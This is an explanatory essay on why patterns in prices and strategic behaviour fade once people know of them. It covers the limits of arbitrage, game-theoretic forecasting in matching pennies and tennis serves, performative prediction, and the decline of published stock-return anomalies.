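*How markets become efficient* (2012), a blog post, cites Farmer and Skouras's estimate that a pattern with a Sharpe ratio of 1 lasts about 10 years, and suggests calling markets "perpetually inefficient". The square-root rule supports a narrower conclusion, that the patterns most likely to last for decades are weak and not much help in forecasting, because traders can detect a pattern with a Sharpe ratio of 2 in a year or two.

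### Why traders stop before a pattern is gone

Some profitable patterns are easy to detect but too small to absorb much money. Farmer and Skouras cite a 2011 study by Menkveld of a high-frequency trader that offered to buy and sell about 14 stocks on two European exchanges. Its annual Sharpe ratio was close to 10, high enough to produce a t-statistic of 2 in about two weeks. The evidence built up this fast because the trader made so many separate bets. Yet the trader earned only about 1,500 euros a day.

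Large trades erode their own profits. In Farmer's model, a pattern would give an average return of $\pi$, and a trader who invests $k$ dollars lowers that return by $k/L$, where $L$ measures how much trading the market can absorb. If other traders do not react to the price change, the profit is

$$k\left(\pi - \frac{k}{L}\right)$$

which is greatest at $k = L\pi/2$. Suppose a share predictably rises by 1 per cent on a certain date, and each 10 million dollars invested takes 0.1 percentage points off the rise, because buying beforehand pushes the price up and selling afterwards pushes it down. Investing 50 million leaves a rise of 0.5 per cent and earns 250,000 dollars. Investing 75 million earns only 187,500, and investing 100 million earns nothing. A trader who understands this stops at 50 million, and half the pattern survives.

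Competition removes more of the predictable rise. If several traders know the pattern and each chooses the most profitable stake given what the others invest, two traders leave a third of the rise and nine leave a tenth. Farmer concludes that an unlimited number would eliminate it. But traders also have to pay to find the pattern, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. Suppose research costs each trader 20,000 dollars. Six traders would each earn about 20,400 dollars before that cost, but if a seventh joined, each would earn about 15,600, too little to cover the research. So only six traders search for the pattern, and a rise of about 0.14 per cent remains.

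This assumes that traders know how much they move the price. Farmer, drawing on experience as a trader, says that even the best traders find this hard to estimate and can easily be wrong by a factor of two. In the example, a lone trader who invested twice the best amount would wipe out the pattern.

Risk and the cost of funds also limit the size of a position. Noguer i Alonso writes the condition for the best position, $q^*$, as

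$$m = C'(q^*) + \gamma\,\sigma^2 q^* + F'(q^*)$$

Here $m$ is the forecast return and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. The terms on the right are what one more dollar adds to trading costs, the charge for risk (which depends on the trader's risk aversion, $\gamma$) and funding costs. The trader stops adding to the position when these terms add up to the forecast return, even if the forecast is good.

### When investors withdraw their money

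Most traders who specialise in mispriced assets manage other people's money. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that these traders can lose this funding just when prices are most wrong. They use "arbitrage" for any trade against a mispricing, including trades that can lose money.

Their numerical example can be restated for a company with one million shares, each worth 100 dollars. A group of specialist funds knows this value, and everyone else will eventually learn it. Pessimistic traders would push the price down to 70 dollars, but the funds invest all of their 20 million dollars and keep it at 90. The traders then become more pessimistic, and without the funds the price would fall to 60. The funds lose about 3 million dollars on their shares, and their clients withdraw another 20 cents for every dollar lost. The price settles at 76.36 dollars. A buyer at that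 price would eventually make 31 per cent, compared with 11 per cent at 90 dollars, but the funds have had to sell about 8,000 of their 222,000 shares.

Withdrawals account for only the last 78 cents of the price fall in this example. The price would have been 80 dollars if clients had replaced the losses, and 77.14 if they had neither added nor withdrawn money. But the effect of withdrawals grows quickly when clients are more nervous. If they withdrew two dollars for every dollar lost, the funds would have to sell everything and the price would fall to 60.

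Funds that expect pessimism to deepen also invest less at first. They commit all their money only if the chance of this is below 35 per cent. At 50 per cent they hold some cash back, and the first price is 87.43 dollars instead of 90.

Clients can behave like this without being foolish, because they can't see whether a fund has made a bad decision or had bad luck, and they can learn little from a few years of returns. Shleifer and Vishny report that buying "value" shares, which are cheap relative to measures such as the company's book value, had only about a 60 per cent chance of beating the S&P 500 index over one year. If the yearly differences in return are independent and normally distributed, that implies a Sharpe ratio of about 0.25 relative to the index, and a client would need about 62 years of results to reach a t-statistic of 2.

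Shleifer and Vishny give the shares of American commercial banks in 1990 and 1991 as a historical example. As the shares fell sharply, many value investors bought heavily. Prices kept falling, and many of these investors lost most of the funds they managed and had to sell, which put further pressure on the shares. Bank shares then earned very high returns, but many of the value funds had not lasted long enough to benefit. This sequence matches the model, but it is weak evidence that the shares were underpriced, because investors may have wanted a high expected return for the risk that the banks would fail.

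Funds can protect themselves by forbidding withdrawals for a time, though clients then risk being stuck with a bad manager. Investors with money of their own can also step in. Shleifer and Vishny reply that such investors often lack the specialist knowledge, or have already bought by the time the price is furthest from the asset's value. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* fits a model to data on hedge funds and estimates that the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, falling to 0.80 points among those who survive the first year. These model estimates suggest that restrictions on withdrawals reduce the problem without removing it.

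### The adaptive markets hypothesis

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the amount of predictability that survives is fixed as long as the cost of information, its quality and people's attitude to risk stay the same. In 2004 the economist Andrew Lo proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis, in which traders use rules of thumb and learn by trial and error. Profitable strategies spread and unprofitable ones die out, so predictability rises and falls with the number of competitors and the conditions they face.

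Some evidence fits this picture. Dameron, in *Getting an Edge in today's Financial Markets is Possible*, reports on a study by Allan Timmermann and two co-authors that found short "pockets" of predictability in American share returns, separated by longer periods with little or none. Patterns can also grow stronger. Farmer and Geanakoplos describe a second trading signal that became available in 1983, after a change in reporting rules, and forecast prices increasingly well for more than a decade.

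Lo's hypothesis is hard to falsify. Its supporters can say that traders have learned if a pattern fades, that the environment has changed if it grows, and that traders have not yet adapted if it stays the same. Farmer and Geanakoplos could at least name a specific rule change, but anyone who looks for a change afterwards will usually find one. Equilibrium theory has a similar weakness. Farmer and Geanakoplos report the sceptic's complaint that the theory is close to a tautology when it requires prices to be martingales only under risk-neutral probabilities.

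Supporters of the adaptive view could make it testable by stating in advance which patterns should disappear first. Patterns with high Sharpe ratios and room for a lot of capital should disappear sooner than weak or small ones. Predicting that prices will reflect more information when research becomes cheaper would not distinguish the adaptive view from Grossman and Stiglitz's model, which implies the same thing. A better test would be whether a faded pattern returns after the traders who exploited it go out of business. Grossman and Stiglitz's model would give no reason for it to return if the cost and quality of information and attitudes to risk had stayed the same.

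## Can people who react to each other's forecasts be predicted?

A trader who finds a pattern in prices removes part of it by trading on it. In a two-person game, players also have a reason to remove patterns in their own moves, because an opponent who finds one can profit at their expense. In matching pennies, the simplest example, players A and B each turn a penny heads or tails up at the same moment. If the pennies match, B pays A a dollar. If they don't, A pays B a dollar.

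If A notices that B shows heads 60 per cent of the time, A can always show heads, winning 60 rounds in 100 and losing 40, for an average gain of 20 cents a round. A has nothing to exploit only if B shows each side half the time and in an unpredictable order. If B alternates between heads and tails, A wins every round after spotting the pattern. The same holds for A's choices, so in the only equilibrium both players choose at random with equal probabilities. Each player then knows the other's strategy exactly but still can't predict which side the other will show next.

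B can't work out the equilibrium probabilities without knowing what A stands to win. Suppose B has to pay three dollars when both pennies show heads, while the other payments stay at one dollar. In equilibrium B then shows heads a third of the time, because that makes heads and tails equally good for A.

### When players don't know each other's payoffs

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young replaced the dollars with snacks. If both pennies show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of chips. They play once a day and their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each snack, and they can learn only from each other's past choices.

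Suppose B's choices over ten days seem to alternate between heads and tails, so A expects tails tomorrow and decides to show tails. If B is also a good forecaster, B foresees this and shows heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. So if both are good forecasters, at least one of them must be choosing at random, and the other must know roughly what the probabilities are.

But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both sides are exactly equally attractive. If the record so far leads B to think that A will show heads with probability 12.7 per cent, B will randomise only if

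$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink Coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

where $u$ measures B's satisfaction. Ten rounds can unfold in only about a million ways, so B can arrive at no more than about a million different forecasts. B's tastes, on the other hand, can take any value within a range. The chance that they satisfy the equation exactly for one of those forecasts is zero, and so at least one player must be forecasting badly.

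This version of the argument assumes that players care only about the next round. James Jordan showed in 1993 that such players can't learn to play a mixed equilibrium. Foster and Young extended the result to players with any degree of patience, including those who might lose a round on purpose to mislead their opponent. Their theorem covers two-person games in which one side's gain is almost exactly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires mixing among all the available actions. The players optimise perfectly, learn only from observed actions and start out slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. With probability one, at least one of them never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules they use. Learning here means that the average squared forecast error shrinks to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed.

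The theorem depends heavily on the assumption of perfect optimisation. A player who finds one side better by even a billionth of a cent has to choose it every time. The argument doesn't apply to people who are willing to randomise between two nearly equal options, so the theorem doesn't show that real players can't learn to predict each other's probabilities.

The result also concerns only the players' own forecasts. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may still find regular averages. Their example is fictitious play, a rule under which each player assumes that the opponent will keep choosing heads as often as in the past, and picks the best reply. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approach fifty-fifty, although the players hardly ever randomise. An observer who knew the rule could predict nearly every choice, even though the averages alone might look like the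 result of coin tosses.

### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

A tennis serve is a version of matching pennies with unequal payoffs. The server aims left or right, and the receiver guesses which side to favour. In an example from *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023), a server who aims left wins 58 per cent of points if the receiver favours that side and 79 per cent otherwise. A server who aims right wins 49 per cent if the receiver favours that side and 73 per cent otherwise. In equilibrium the receiver favours the left two-thirds of the time, and the server wins 65 per cent of points whether aiming left or right.

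Nobody can observe the payoffs in a real match, but the theory still makes two testable predictions. Serves to the left and right should win the same share of points, even if the server uses one side more. The order of the serves should also be random, because a receiver could exploit any pattern.

In their 2001 paper *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, Mark Walker and John Wooders tested both predictions on about 3,000 serves from ten men's championship matches. Win rates agreed with the theory, but servers changed sides more often than it predicts. The agreement on win rates was weaker evidence than it seemed. Gauriot and colleagues simulated receivers who favoured the left 60 per cent of the time instead of two-thirds. With as few matches as Walker and Wooders had, the tests then in use would have detected this error at most 8.5 per cent of the time, barely above their 5 per cent false-alarm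 rate.

Studies of penalty kicks have a similar weakness, because most kickers take few penalties and rarely face the same goalkeeper twice, so researchers have to combine contests with different payoffs. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta examined 1,417 kicks and found that only 2 of 22 regular kickers scored significantly more often on one side than the other, when chance alone would produce about one. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues and confirmed some of the theory's broader predictions, including that kickers aim for the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there.

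Gauriot and colleagues had far more data, with 465,262 serves recorded by a ball-tracking camera system in matches played between 2005 and 2009. Players serve alternately from the right side of the court, called the deuce court, and the left, called the ad court.

| Serve | Aimed left (%) | Points won, left (%) | Points won, right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, first serve, deuce court | 45.1 | 65.0 | 64.7 |
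| Men, first serve, ad court | 46.2 | 63.9 | 63.8 |
| Men, second serve, deuce court | 30.0 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Men, second serve, ad court | 33.5 | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| Women, first serve, deuce court | 47.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| Women, first serve, ad court | 52.1 | 56.6 | 56.0 |
| Women, second serve, deuce court | 38.8 | 46.3 | 45.6 |
| Women, second serve, ad court | 41.1 | 44.3 | 46.1 |

Men sent 70 per cent of their second serves from the deuce court to the right and won almost the same share of points on both sides. These averages combine players of different ability, so the formal test compares win rates within each match. For men, the test did not come close to rejecting the theory, although a simulation showed that it could usually detect a receiver who favoured the left 65 per cent of the time instead of two-thirds.

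Women fitted the theory less well. The test involves a random draw, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on the same data, and it rejected equal win rates on women's first serves in 45 per cent of the runs. The receiver's choices make the server's two sides equally good, so the researchers divided the matches by the receiver's rank. Win rates were equal against women in the top half of the rankings but not against the others. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that poor receivers lose so many points to men's faster serves that few such men reach the top tournaments.

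The second prediction failed for both sexes. The average correlation between one first serve and the next was −0.086 for men and −0.150 for women. For a player who uses both sides equally, this would mean switching sides on about 54 per cent of serves for men and 57 per cent for women. These figures somewhat overstate the tendency to switch, because even a random order gives a correlation of about −0.03 in sequences this short. Higher-ranked men switched less, but rank made no clear difference among women.

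Frequent switching isn't necessarily a mistake. If receivers return a serve better when the previous one went to the same spot, the server gains something by changing sides, and the best order is no longer random. Opponents also seem to gain little from the habit. With the payoffs in the example, a receiver who could foresee a shift of four percentage points in the server's aim would win only about one more point in 100.

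Students in laboratories do much worse. In Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, 25 pairs of students each played a simple card game 105 times. They failed every run of the test for equal win rates that male tennis players passed. It isn't clear that skill at one game carries over to another. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers played the equilibrium in abstract laboratory games, but Levitt, John List and David Reiley couldn't replicate the result.

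### Crowds that try to avoid each other

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a similar problem for a crowd, based on a bar in Santa Fe called El Farol. Each week 100 people decide separately whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if at most 60 do. If they all believe a forecast of 50, everyone goes, and if they all believe a forecast of 70, everyone stays at home. A forecasting method therefore can't work for long if everyone adopts it.

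The crowd's average behavior can still be easy to forecast. Suppose people like a pleasant evening at the bar as much as they dislike an unpleasant one. There is then an equilibrium in which each person goes with probability of about 60 per cent. Attendance averages about 60, with a standard deviation of about 5, so an outsider can be fairly sure it will fall between 50 and 70. But the outsider can't predict whether the bar will be too full, which is what the people deciding whether to go want to know.

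Arthur's simulated people each had several rules of thumb, such as expecting the same attendance as last week, and followed whichever had recently been most accurate instead of deciding at random. Attendance averaged about 60 but kept fluctuating. Nothing in the simulation was random once it had started, so someone who knew everybody's rules could have calculated next week's attendance exactly, but the simulated people knew only past attendance.

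In 1997, the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Players remember which side won in the last few rounds. In the standard version, each player has two fixed tables that give a choice for every possible recent history, and uses the table that would have won more often so far. There are eight possible histories if players remember three rounds, and 256 if they remember eight.

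Whether the recent history helps predict the winning side depends on the number of possible histories divided by the number of players. In simulations with two tables per player, it does not help when this ratio is below about 0.34. With 101 players and eight histories, the ratio is 0.08. If one side tended to win after a particular history, enough players would have a table that let them exploit the tendency, and their choices would remove it. With 256 histories, the ratio is 2.5, and the players' tables are too few and too rigid for them to exploit every tendency, so some remain.

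This is efficiency in Fama's sense, defined relative to a stated set of information. When the ratio is low, an observer who looks back further than the players do can still find patterns. Even when the outcome is unpredictable, the players can divide themselves badly between the two sides. Many switch to the same successful table at once, and the size of the crowd then swings more than it would if everyone tossed a coin. The figure of 0.34 is not an estimate for real markets, because the players in this game can't invent new tables or leave.

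### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

Some forecasts prevent what they predict, as when a forecast of a slump leads a central bank to cut interest rates. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded from such cases that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a forecaster can account for the reaction to a forecast in advance, and Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls.

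Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains the argument. Let $P$ be the public forecast and $R(P)$ the outcome that follows when people hear it. The forecaster needs a number for which

$$R(P) = P$$

A forecast can come true even when everyone reacts to it. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point. Suppose attendance at a bar is 100 minus half the forecast. A forecast of 40 brings in 80 people and a forecast of 80 brings in 60, so both are wrong. A forecast of about 67 brings in about 67 people, so it is right.

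Some forecast must match attendance if attendance changes continuously with the forecast. Attendance can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100, so as the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the gap between the two must be zero somewhere. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Attendance is a whole number, so it can't change continuously, but this matters little in a large crowd. A forecast of 67 would be wrong by less than one person.

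If people's reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose 100 people all go to a bar when the attendance forecast is 60 or less, and all stay at home otherwise. Attendance is then always 100 or 0, but neither number is a correct forecast, because everybody stays at home if the forecast is 100 and goes if it is 0.

Some sudden reactions still allow a correct public forecast. Suppose depositors withdraw their money from a bank only when more than half of them are forecast to do so. A forecast of either 0 or 100 per cent would then come true. Palacio-Vera calls people who copy what they expect others to do "trackers" and people who do the opposite "hermits". If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecaster whom everyone believes can make a correct public forecast even when a correct secret one is impossible.

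The fixed-point argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but Palacio-Vera stresses that finding it requires knowing people's whole reaction to the forecast, including how far they believe it. If the crowd responds only half as strongly as the forecaster thinks, attendance is 100 minus a quarter of the forecast. A forecast of 66.7 then brings in 83 people, and the correct forecast would have been 80. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when the future is uncertain, a statistically correct forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

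Perdomo showed that a forecaster can handle sudden reactions by randomising. In the bar example, everyone goes if the forecast is 60 or less. Suppose the forecaster announces 60 on about 60 per cent of nights, chosen at random, and 61 on the rest. Average attendance and the average forecast are both about 60.4. Yet the forecast is wrong by at least 40 people every night, and anyone who checked only the nights with a forecast of 60 would find the bar always full. Perdomo's method can pass much stricter tests than a comparison of averages, as long as those tests treat nearly equal forecasts alike.

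All these arguments take the crowd's reaction as given. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, considered someone who wants above all to prove the forecaster wrong. Suppose this person knows all the forecaster's information and has time to work out what it implies. If it implied that they would choose tea, they would realize this and choose coffee. The information therefore implies either a false forecast or none, even if the forecaster keeps the forecast secret.

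A forecaster can still succeed by using information that the other person doesn't realise the forecaster has. In 1966 David Lewis and Jane Richardson also objected that each side needs enough time to finish a calculation that includes the other's, and that it may be impossible for both to have it. Scriven's conditions are far from those of a market, where traders keep their data and methods secret and care more about profit than about proving a forecaster wrong.

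### Correcting a forecast by trial and error

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react to a forecast can announce one, see what happens, and announce that outcome as the next forecast. If attendance is 100 minus half the forecast, a first forecast of 60 leads to attendance of 70. Announcing 70 then leads to 65, and the next two rounds give 67.5 and 66.25. Each round halves the gap between attendance and the forecast that would come true, which is about 66.7.

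Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this process for statistical models that a user retrains on new data after acting on the old model's predictions. A bank, for example, may charge people a higher interest rate because its model expects them to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles at a single stable model if

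$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the penalty for errors curves, and $\beta$ is an upper limit on how fast the penalty's slope can change. With squared errors and a single number to forecast, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal. The condition is then that raising the forecast by one person must change attendance by less than one person.

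When people react more strongly to a forecast, retraining can fail even though a correct forecast exists. Suppose attendance is 150 minus one and a half times the forecast, within the limits of 0 and 100. A forecast of 60 would come true. But a forecaster who starts at 62 and uses each result as the next forecast sees attendance of 57, then 64.5, then 53.25, and ends up alternating between forecasts of 0 and 100. Smaller corrections solve the problem in this case, because the error halves each time if the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way towards each new result.

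Retraining is also safer when part of the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a fraction $\alpha$ of the outcome never reacts, the permitted strength of the reaction rises by a factor of $1/(1-\alpha)$. If half the crowd in the last example ignored the forecast, adding one person to the forecast would lower attendance by 0.75 people instead of 1.5, and full corrections would work.

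A forecaster who can influence the outcome may also have a reason to avoid the self-consistent forecast. Suppose the chance of an event is 60 per cent plus a fifth of the announced probability. An announcement of 75 per cent is self-consistent, because it makes the real chance 60 plus 15, or 75 per cent. An announcement of 83.3 per cent overstates the real chance, which rises only to 76.7 per cent, but it gives a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the forecaster is rewarded both for being accurate and for making the outcome more predictable.

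When forecasts affect outcomes, a forecaster who is right on average can have a much larger error than one who is slightly off. In an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and a number slightly above it is right on average, but has a squared error of about 0.25 and explains none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster always announces 0, the event happens only 1 per cent of the time and the squared error falls to 0.01. Always announcing 100 per cent would give the same error, but the event would then happen 99 per cent of the time, which would be harmful if the event were a bank failure.

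### Learning that may never settle

In these examples, one forecaster adjusts to a crowd whose reactions stay the same. When every player is learning, the behavior each one is trying to predict keeps changing. Suppose both players in matching pennies always choose the best reply to the other's last move. If both start with heads, B switches to tails, then A switches to tails, then B returns to heads, and then A does too. They repeat this cycle every four rounds and never reach the equilibrium.

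Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Doyne Farmer tested how common such behavior is by generating games at random and having two simulated players learn them. The players used simple rules, such as repeating what had worked well or choosing the move most likely to beat the opponent's recent moves. According to a summary by INET Oxford, an economics research institute, the players easily found the equilibrium in simple games. In complicated games, players whose interests agreed were still likely to settle, but players with opposed interests usually kept changing their strategies, often chaotically. Cycles of best replies like the one in matching pennies were common in these games and made the players less likely to settle.

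INET Oxford compares this with children who learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly by about age eight, while nobody has worked out perfect play in chess. Tennis fits the comparison reasonably well. A server has two main directions to choose from and thousands of serves to practise with, and the best players come close to equilibrium. Traders have far more options, and their opponents change over the years.

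But games with random payoffs may not resemble an economy, where prices and contracts give people information that the simulated players lacked. INET Oxford itself says the implications for economics hold only if the results carry over. Even when players don't reach equilibrium, an observer who knew their learning rules could forecast a chaotic game for a few rounds, much as meteorologists forecast the weather for a few days. A player with the same knowledge would use it to win, and an opponent who kept losing would have a reason to change their learning rules, which could make the forecasts wrong.

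## Do patterns in stock and currency prices vanish once traders know them?

Traders on the losing side of a price pattern have a reason to change what they do, just as a player who keeps losing at matching pennies does. Timmermann and Granger (2004), in *Efficient market hypothesis and forecasting*, argued that stable price patterns therefore disappear once many investors have found them. On this view, returns can be predictable for a while, but no forecasting rule should keep working for long. Dameron gives the example of investment managers who used satellite pictures of Home Depot's car parks to predict the retailer's quarterly earnings. Such methods gave them an edge until others copied them.

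If Timmermann and Granger are right, a pattern's returns should fall after people discover it, and fall further where trading is cheap. If instead a researcher found the pattern by luck, its returns should vanish as soon as the original data end, even if nobody trades on it. If the returns are a risk premium, they should continue after everyone has read about them, because investors still dislike the risk.

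### Returns before and after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tested these ideas on 97 variables that 80 studies had linked to future share returns. For most variables, they ranked American shares and calculated the return on a "long-short" portfolio, made by buying the fifth that should do best according to the original study and selling short the fifth that should do worst. This return is the difference between the two groups' returns.

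The average portfolio earned 0.58 per cent a month in the years the original researchers studied. Returns were 26 per cent lower between the end of those years and publication, a period averaging 56 months, and 58 per cent lower after publication. An investor with 10,000 dollars on each side would have made about 58 dollars a month in the original sample, 43 between then and publication, and 25 after publication.

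Comparing the periods before and after publication roughly separates the effect of luck from that of trading. Luck does not carry over to new data, so its whole contribution should disappear before most traders can have read the study. Some traders probably saw a draft, so 26 per cent is an upper limit on the effect of luck. The remaining 32 percentage points are therefore a lower limit on the effect of trading by people who learned of the pattern from the publication.

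This split is imprecise. Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put the standard error of the 26 per cent at around 10 percentage points. McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, a study of 82 variables, estimated the two declines at 10 and 35 per cent, a gap of 25 points. The estimated effect of trading therefore changed less between drafts than the estimated effect of luck.

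Traders' behaviour also changed after publication. Short sellers increased their bets against shares with low predicted returns, relative to those with high predicted returns. A pattern's returns began to move more closely with those of other published patterns and less closely with those of unpublished ones, as they would if the same funds were trading on all the published patterns. Returns fell less where the shares were risky or costly to trade. McLean and Pontiff also found that returns fell most for the patterns with the highest original returns, but this is weaker evidence, because the highest measured returns probably owed the most to luck.

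### How many of the patterns were ever real?

In 2016 Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu argued that "most claimed research findings in financial economics are likely false". Journals rarely publish ideas that fail, so readers can't tell how many ideas a researcher tried before one reached a t-statistic of 2. They therefore proposed raising the threshold to about 3. Of 296 published patterns that had passed the usual test, between 80 and 158 failed their stricter tests.

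Chen and Zimmermann reply that a pattern can fail a strict test and still be real. When they simulated the model that Harvey and his colleagues estimated, 81 per cent of the findings that passed the old hurdle but not the new one were true, and only about 6 per cent of all published findings were false.

They also estimate how much luck inflates a typical result. Let the reported t-statistic be $t = \theta + Z$, where $\theta$ is the pattern's true strength and $Z$ is luck, with a variance of 1. If true strengths are normally distributed around zero with variance $\sigma_\theta^2$, the best estimate of a pattern's true strength is

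$$E[\theta \mid t] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{1+\sigma_\theta^2}\right) t$$

Published t-statistics are so widely spread that $\sigma_\theta$ must be about 3, so researchers should shrink a reported result by only a tenth. More elaborate models put the shrinkage at 10 to 15 per cent. Of the 207 patterns that Chen and Zimmermann examined, 74 had t-statistics above 4. Luck alone would produce a t-statistic that large about once in 16,000 attempts, so finding 74 by luck would require testing more than a million worthless ideas.

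Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang reported in 2020 that only 35 per cent of 452 patterns passed even the ordinary test of statistical significance. In *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (2023), Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen showed how that figure depends on researchers' choices. They got 55.6 per cent with a longer sample, a slightly different set of patterns and their own way of building portfolios. The figure rose to 61.3 per cent when they left out patterns that the original studies had never found significant, and to 82.4 per cent when they also measured alpha instead of the raw return. A standard correction for testing many patterns at once lowered it to 75.6 per cent. Two of the three researchers work at AQR Capital Management, an investment firm that may use similar strategies, but all three have published their data and code.

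Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts studied 36 patterns based on company accounts and found that average alpha was about 60 per cent lower both before and after the original sample period. Traders who read a study cannot have lowered returns from decades earlier. Chen and Zimmermann suggest that older markets differed in relevant ways, such as having fewer small, hard-to-trade shares.

*Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) found that in major markets outside the United States, the average pattern earned about two-thirds as much after the original sample ended as it had in the original American data. Most of the original researchers had never looked at those markets, so luck can't easily explain these returns. On balance, the evidence suggests that most of the patterns were real but smaller than the published figures.

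### Publication or cheaper trading?

Reading about a pattern is not enough to remove it, because traders must also commit enough money to trading it. Jacobs and Müller followed 241 patterns in 39 markets from 1980 to 2015. In the United States, returns from trading the patterns fell by 62 per cent after publication, close to McLean and Pontiff's figure. None of the other 38 markets had a reliable decline, although some tests found one among the largest shares in major markets. Jacobs and Müller conclude that barriers to investing across borders keep markets separate.

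Publication may matter less than McLean and Pontiff thought, even in the United States. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) searched 29,000 accounting ratios by computer, with no theory of why any of them should matter. They selected those with t-statistics above 2 in the years that each published study had covered. After those years, the patterns found by computer kept 51 per cent of their original returns and the published ones kept 53 per cent.

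The mined patterns also lasted a long time. The strongest ones in data from 1963 to 1980 involved company investment, share issues and similar themes that academics mostly wrote about later. Their average returns did not fall between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they were only 40 per cent of their pre-1981 level. The timing suggests that the spread of the internet and cheaper trading contributed, but such general changes can't be the whole explanation, because when McLean and Pontiff compared each pattern only with others in the same month, returns were still 53 per cent lower after publication. Perhaps traders found some of the mined patterns themselves, or weakened them by trading on similar published ones.

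Chen and colleagues also tested the idea that risk premiums should survive after traders learn about them. The original studies had attributed only 18 per cent of the published patterns to risk, and that 18 per cent faded too. Either the researchers had mistaken mispricing for risk, or the risks had changed.

In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) estimate how much is left of about 200 published patterns. They split the data at the end of 2005, when computerised trading was spreading. They also repeated the calculation using only the largest companies, roughly 3,000 of them, which together make up 90 per cent of the market's value.

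| Median return, per cent a month | Through 2005 | After 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Larger companies only | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The median fell by about 60 per cent among all shares and by 73 per cent among the larger ones, which are cheaper to trade. This fits Timmermann and Granger's argument, although part of the fall must be because luck had raised the returns in the original studies. Among larger companies after 2005, the t-statistics had a variance of 1.09, when luck alone would give 1. A formula like Chen and Zimmermann's implies that only about 8 per cent of any measured return is likely to be real, which reduces the best performer's return from 0.66 per cent a month to 0.06. Chen and Welch did not test strategies that change their holdings as conditions change or combine many signals by machine learning, and some of those seem to do better.

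Estimates of the speed of decay are less certain. In *Predicting Factor Decay*, Lee (2026) examined whether the returns on one type of share predict those on another, using 30 pairings of standard portfolios from 1990 to 2024. Only seven showed a clear exponential decline. Four of those seven forecast how small companies would do relative to large ones, with half-lives of 2.4 to 4.1 years. With a half-life of three years, about a tenth of a signal remains after ten years. But these half-lives come from pairings that visibly decayed, so they are a poor guide to the other 23. Lee also found that the strongest signals faded fastest, which would happen if part of their initial strength was luck. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) adds that changes in risk premiums, volatility, trading costs or the sample can all produce a decline that looks as if it were caused by too many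 traders.

### Joining the S&P 500

In 1986 Andrei Shleifer, and separately Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel, reported that a company's shares rose by about 3 per cent when a committee added it to the S&P 500 index. The clear cause is that funds tracking the index have to buy the shares, whatever the price. Joining the index doesn't change the company's business, so the price wouldn't move if it reflected only value. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) traces the pattern from 1980 to 2020.

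| Average abnormal return, per cent | Shares added | Shares removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 3.4 | −4.6 |
| 1990s | 7.4 | −16.1 |
| 2000s | 5.2 | −12.4 |
| 2010s | under 1 | close to 0 |

The jump in a stock's price when it joins an index more than doubled in the decade after its discovery, as index funds grew. Greenwood and Sammon write the price change as $M \times D$, where $D$ is the fraction of the company that index funds have to buy and $M$ is how far the price moves for each per cent bought. $D$ has risen from close to zero in the early 1990s to above 6 per cent now, so the jump would have become very large if $M$ had stayed the same.

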